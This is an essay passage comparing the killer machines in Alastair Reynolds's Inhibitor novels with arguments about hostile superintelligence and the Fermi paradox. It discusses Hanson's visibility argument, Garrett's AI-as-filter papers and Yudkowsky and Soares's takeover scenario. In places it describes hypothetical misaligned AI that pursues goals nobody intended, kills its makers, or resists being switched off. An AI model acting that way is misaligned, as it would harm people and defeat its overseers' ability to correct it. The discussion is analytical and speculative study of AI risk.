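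Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought the predators unrealistic because a mutated probe could still mine asteroids, as its ancestors did, and wouldn't need to live on prey alone. They added a term *AP* to the second equation for this extra food, with *A* greater than *m*, so the predators multiply even without prey. They drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy in their place, so an observer should still see probes everywhere.

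Hanson took Forgan's result to apply to berserkers in general, writing in a tweet reproduced in Fourmilab's *CONTEXT* (2021) that "Berserkers don't explain Great Silence". That conclusion is too broad, because both papers model machines hunting other machines and neither includes a civilisation. Forgan's prey survive because his predators depend on them for food, but the Inhibitors don't eat their victims, so they could kill every one without starving.

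The model by Chen and colleagues is closer to Reynolds's story in that respect, and its hunters do wipe out their prey. But they multiply without limit, whereas the Inhibitors apparently stop once there are enough of them. A proper test would need civilisations that appear at random and spread, and machines that respond after a delay and otherwise keep their numbers down.

### Machines that nobody can see

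Killer machines can explain the absence of aliens only if the machines are also hard to detect, as small ones that spend most of their time dormant could be. Kowald notes that NASA's *Dawn* spacecraft found no probe on Ceres or Vesta, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, but a few black cubes would be easy to miss. Ivliev argues that sensible machines would expand quietly anyway, using lightweight probes and slow, controlled copying. A single civilisation could fill its part of the galaxy this way in about ten million years. He still expects such machines to leave some traces near the Sun, and takes the lack of any as evidence that no old civilisation within reach of us ever achieved such an expansion.

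Other galaxies are a bigger difficulty. The Inhibitors' plan is for the Milky Way, but as Ćirković points out, astronomers haven't found a civilisation running a whole galaxy elsewhere either. Kipping's figures show how strange this is if intelligence is common. If infections spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one starting in every million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one in every billion would be enough.

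The Inhibitors could have colonised other galaxies too, but that would make them far more powerful than they seem in the novel. Each galaxy could also have had its own Dawn War and its own machines, but the explanation would then lose the single cause that made it attractive. If civilisations are so rare that most galaxies never produce one, that rarity could also explain the Milky Way's silence without the Inhibitors.

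Reynolds leaned towards rarity as the explanation in 2003, though he told Locus that he changed his opinion weekly. As a teenager he had taken it for granted that aliens existed, and he came to doubt it partly through reading Benford. Ćirković would object that rarity makes Earth special, an assumption that has often proved wrong in astronomy. But rarity is the better explanation on present evidence, because it accounts for every galaxy at once and doesn't require machines to stay hidden and keep following their orders for a billion years.

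## The Inhibitors in the debate about hostile superintelligence

The rarity of spacefaring species explains the empty sky better than killer machines do, but the Inhibitors might still matter to the debate about superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly everything. People who fear that AI will exterminate us rarely mention the Inhibitors, even though the machines are ancient, powerful, artificial and hostile.

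### Who mentions the Inhibitors

No major paper or book on AI safety seems to discuss *Redemption Ark*. Most of the people who write about the Inhibitors are reviewers, bloggers and writers on the Fermi paradox, and they treat the machines as an example of berserkers. Ćirković's scholarly citation of Reynolds does not concern AI risk.

In *Voices of the Future*, Williams, host of the Stories From Space podcast, says Reynolds influenced his thinking about the Fermi paradox. He also credits Reynolds's Conjoiners and Demarchists with leading him to Ray Kurzweil and the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine progress outruns human understanding. But he discusses the Inhibitors only as berserkers. He wonders whether they inspired Liu Cixin's "dark forest", in which civilisations hide for fear of attack, but offers no evidence that they did.

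Even writers who connect AI with the lack of evidence for alien civilizations tend to cite other fiction. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) mentions Saberhagen's berserkers and the *Terminator* films. The novel has therefore had almost no influence on the AI debate. But one argument in that debate has an exception that closely resembles the Inhibitors.

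### Why hostile AI makes a poor filter

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. It may lie behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever gets started, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail. Hanson ruled out hostile AI, a seemingly obvious candidate for a filter ahead of us: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

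*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, explains his reasoning ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). An AI able to destroy its makers could probably also leave its planet, and most goals would give it reasons to. If AIs had killed and replaced most civilisations, we should see many of these machines spreading through space, or they should already have killed us.

So it is hard to believe both that the filter lies ahead and that a spreading AI is the main danger. But the argument doesn't show that AI is safe. According to the post, a planet might have one chance in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, which would account for the silence by itself, and an intelligent species might still have a terrifying one chance in ten of surviving AI.

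A couple of years earlier, Katja Grace had made a stronger claim. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she argued that an AI takeover of the reachable universe is much less likely than it seems. She combined the visibility argument with the self-indication assumption, the rule that favours theories with more observers in our position. If on one theory a single civilisation in our region reaches our stage and builds an AI that spreads, while on another a million reach our stage and all stop before spreading, the rule favours the second theory by a million to one.

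Her title is broader than her argument. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then stayed there would be a filter like any other, and her reasoning makes such filters more likely. The result also depends on which rule is used. Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, she found that the answer reverses depending on whether AIs count as observers.

One reader of the 2012 post objected that we might not see the machines coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, they would cross the galaxy only about a hundred years behind the light from their departure, so hardly anyone would have time to notice them. Another reader replied that machines this fast would soon take most of the places where new civilisations could arise. A typical civilisation that saw an empty sky would then appear early in the universe's history, whereas Earth formed billions of years after many similar planets. The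 reply seems only partly right to me, because it makes our late arrival surprising but not impossible.

 

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) pushes the visibility argument too far. He restates the Fermi paradox as "Machines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe", but a machine doesn't need consciousness to spread. Dougan also thinks intelligent species dwindle because they stop having enough children. If he is right, few may have lasted long enough to build such machines.

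### Machines that suppress others without spreading visibly

The visibility argument assumes that a victorious AI uses what it has won. The Inhibitors don't, and readers of the 2012 post proposed very similar scenarios. One described a "Berzerker's Garden", in which the galaxy's first lasting civilisation values wilderness, buries outposts in the crust of every planet, and destroys any species able and inclined to turn the galaxy into something else. Another suggested that we might live in the territory of an older species' AI, which lets civilisations get as far as ours but forbids them to colonise galaxies. He hoped the real explanation was some hidden rarity.

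If such machines exist, we can't infer from the silence how dangerous our own AI would be. They would exterminate a rogue AI that killed its makers and spread into space, just as they would a living species. The sky would look equally empty whether AI destroyed one civilisation in ten or nine in ten. Anyone reassured by the visibility argument therefore has to believe that machines like the Inhibitors are unlikely.

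Machines like the Inhibitors probably don't exist, though their restraint isn't absurd. Watching every star closely would take 15 million or so sentinels, which would use little material by the standards of machines that can dismantle planets, and adding more would bring little benefit. Moving stars needn't be conspicuous either. Ignoring the pull of everything else in the galaxy, shifting a star 1,000 light years in three billion years would require an average speed of only 0.1 kilometres per second. If the machines waited until the last 100 million years, they would need 3 kilometres per second and 900 times the energy. It therefore makes sense to start early and push gently, and a distant astronomer might well miss that. But the Sun would presumably need a push too, and nobody has found anything pushing it.

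According to *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that the absence of visitors means extraterrestrial life doesn't exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that any intelligent species would see where unlimited growth leads, give it up, and try to destroy any species that didn't. This is close to the lesson the Inhibitors' builders drew from the Dawn War. The argument also explains why the enforcers don't fill the galaxy themselves, since that would break their own rule.

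The 2018 paper supports Tipler's position. It proposes that the first species to reach the stars wipes out all competition just by expanding, much as builders flatten an anthill, and that even if its members are careful, their probes probably won't be. This is a fair objection to Sagan and Newman, because a species that decides to hold back must also build machines that will hold back for a billion years after it can no longer correct them.

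An AI that pursued a goal nobody intended would be even less likely to show restraint. Most goals have no stopping point, and more energy and spare parts make even a modest goal more secure. An AI might care only about something inside its own solar system, as another of the LessWrong readers pointed out, or spread as quietly as Ivliev expects. But the Inhibitors are the answer only if the first AI to win a galaxy wants to police all of it and use almost none of it. Few goals fit that description, so this possibility weakens the visibility argument only slightly.

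### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI is the filter, without any need for machines like the Inhibitors. He argues that every technical civilisation develops superintelligence before it can settle other planets, because computing improves much faster than space travel, so all its people are still in one place when the danger arrives. He estimates that a civilisation that can send radio signals lasts 100 to 200 years.

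He then uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and a lifetime to estimate how many civilisations exist at once. With optimistic values for the fractions it reduces to

*N* ≈ 0.01 *L*,

where *L* is the lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the whole galaxy at any moment, which fits the failure of radio searches.

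The difficulty is that the AI may outlive its makers. Garrett describes two ways for a civilisation to die. In one, rival groups hand control of their weapons to AI and a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which destroys people and machines together. That could leave an empty planet, but war would be the cause, and the AI needn't be superintelligent. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need living beings to keep it going, so it should survive them. He also says that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of such machines as further evidence of a filter, but it looks more like evidence against the filter he proposes.

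Paul Gilster, who runs Centauri Dreams, raised this problem. He also doubted the assumption that all civilisations would probably misjudge AI, which he thought was too influenced by our own outlook. One of his readers complained that Garrett's AI helps its makers explore space but never explores it for itself.

The filter would also have to be almost perfectly reliable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. Garrett's equation implies one new civilisation every century, or 50 million in five billion years. If 99% of them failed, 500,000 would survive. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, the failure rate would have to exceed 99.999998%, and in nearly every case the AI would have to perish too. The 2018 paper argues instead that, once we take proper account of how little we know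 about the origin of life and intelligence, it isn't at all unlikely that we are alone. The silence therefore gives us no reason to be pessimistic about our survival, though there may be other reasons.

Garrett recommends regulating AI and spreading to other planets, so that some people survive if an AI turns on its makers elsewhere. Reynolds is sceptical of the second remedy, though he wasn't discussing Garrett. He told Knych that any advance that lets us put people on another world also makes it easier to kill them there. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that a superintelligence could reach a colony before the colonists did. In *Redemption Ark*, humans live around many stars, which gives them time but doesn't make them safe.

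A year later Garrett offered a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations survive but soon stop using technology we can detect. If technology grows exponentially at a rate *α*, a civilisation stays detectable for

*τ* = (1/*α*) ln(*K*max/*K*min),

where *K*min is the level at which we could first notice it and *K*max the level at which it passes beyond our instruments. Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement between the two. If technology doubles every five years, the window is about 100 years, and if an AI-driven civilisation doubles it every year, about 20.

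He calls this a "transcendence filter". The idea is much older than modern AI. Ćirković traces it to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and calls it the first solution to the paradox. It explains why we might miss a radio signal. It explains less well why we see no trace of machines that spread, since a civilisation can change its radios and still leave half-dismantled planets behind. Garrett accepts that large structures might give off detectable waste heat, and wants astronomers to look for it.

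### How the Inhibitors compare with misaligned AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers did not intend, and would kill us all. Their online supplement *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains the ending of the book's extinction story, in which an AI pushes its technology to the limits of what physics allows. They regard the particular inventions as guesses, but are much more confident that a superintelligence would get close to those limits.

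Like this AI, the Inhibitors kill as a means to an end and bear humans no particular malice. They also keep to a purpose that their builders settled on after the Dawn War. Williams says berserkers are frightening because nobody is left to tell them to stand down. AI researchers have a similar worry about a system that resists correction, although its makers might still be alive and giving orders.

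Talking doesn't help against the Inhibitors or a hostile superintelligence. The Inhibitors offer Clavain nothing in return for surrender, because humanity has nothing they need. A superintelligence that could do without human labour would likewise have no reason to bargain. Clavain can't persuade the Inhibitors either, because even when he finds holes in their argument, they have no reason to let him change their goal.

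However, the Inhibitors' victims did not build them, so humans in the novel can't prevent the threat by designing the machines better or declining to make them. Those are the main choices in the debate about AI. It is also unclear whether the Inhibitors are misaligned. Their builders had the monstrous aim of suppressing other species, and the builders' descendants more or less became the machines. Clavain suspects that the Inhibitors have grown more brutal than anyone planned, which would be a partial failure of alignment.

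The Inhibitors also become less capable with age, and were at their strongest long before humans existed. Clavain can therefore hope to outlast them or exploit their mistakes. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be at its weakest on the day it was switched on and would improve until it reached physical limits, so delay would only help it.

Finally, the Inhibitors set out to exterminate spacefaring species, and use lures and sentinels to find them. A misaligned AI might instead kill everyone because it wanted the planet's matter and energy, or because people might switch it off. The anthill in the 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox is a better comparison for this than the Inhibitors are. The difference matters to the victims, because a species can avoid the Inhibitors by staying at home, but that wouldn't protect it from an AI that wanted its planet.

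### The greenfly

Reynolds also wrote about machines closer to misaligned AI than the Inhibitors are. In his short story "Galactic North" (1999), published before any of the novels, the greenfly are self-replicating machines that humans designed to make other worlds habitable. Pirates capture the starship carrying them and torture its captain until she gives up the activation codes. Once released, the machines malfunction. They take planets apart, turn the material into vast numbers of orbiting habitats full of vegetation, and kill the people already there. By 9730 they have destroyed most of human civilisation.

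The greenfly do roughly what their designers wanted, but on a far larger scale and in places where nobody intended it. A few Conjoiners survive for thousands of years beside a pulsar, the dense remnant of a dead star. The greenfly have no use for a pulsar because it gives too little light for plants, but the Inhibitors would have gone there to kill the survivors.

The greenfly also become harder to stop because they absorb parts of the Melding Plague and the Inhibitors' technology. But they aren't a complete model of misaligned AI, because they seem to have no general intelligence, they don't deceive anyone, and criminals release them. The visibility argument also applies directly to them, since a galaxy in which machines had wrapped many stars in greenery would look strange from far away.

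### How the Inhibitors lose

Humans eventually beat the Inhibitors, but not with the cache weapons. After the events of *Redemption Ark*, Clavain's friend Remontoire, another Conjoiner, gets alien technology from Hades, a computer disguised as a neutron star near Resurgam. The technology lets his side keep fighting, but not win. In *Absolution Gap*, the survivors consider asking for help from the Shadows, beings who claim to live in another universe, but decide that contacting them would be too dangerous.

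The Nestbuilders, an alien species that has survived the Inhibitors, provide the help that works. In *Inhibitor Phase*, which runs to 2858, a small group that includes Clavain's brother Warren reaches them and obtains weapons that can destroy the machines. Humans clear the Inhibitors from their part of the galaxy and set up buffer zones to keep the rest out. They then have about 400 good years before the greenfly become a serious threat.

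The war could be won, as Clavain thought, but not in the way he expected. Victory depends on an older civilisation with better weapons and a reason to share them. People facing a hostile superintelligence on Earth could not count on such help. The closest substitute would be another AI, and they would first have to know that they could trust it.

### Reynolds on AI

Reynolds has never presented the Inhibitors as a forecast. In 2003 he told Locus that he had nothing against people fired up by the Singularity, but that "it just doesn't excite me as a writer". He placed himself in the tradition of Clarke and Isaac Asimov and described science fiction as a way of mapping possible futures without predicting which one will happen.

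Reynolds was blunter in his interview with Knych, which seems to date from spring 2025, because he expects his novel *Halcyon Years* to be published that summer. Knych asked about AI because of the simulated people and neural links in the books, and didn't mention the Inhibitors. He said that three AI conferences had invited him to speak or join panels that year, and that he had told people, "I don't know shit about this stuff". He follows the subject only through popular science, and uses AI in his fiction because it creates moral conflicts for his characters. He has watched other science fiction writers become gurus and stop writing, and doesn't want to do the same.

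In the same conversation he called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a "very, very amped up predictive text generator", and said he wouldn't have counted them as AI at any time in the previous few decades. In November 2026 one such model, Anthropic's Claude, worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof.

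Reynolds conceded that AI might find patterns in medical records that no human could. But he was angry that at least 20 of his titles were in a library of pirated books that Meta had used to train its AI, and he feared that cheap machine-written fiction would leave writers without a living.
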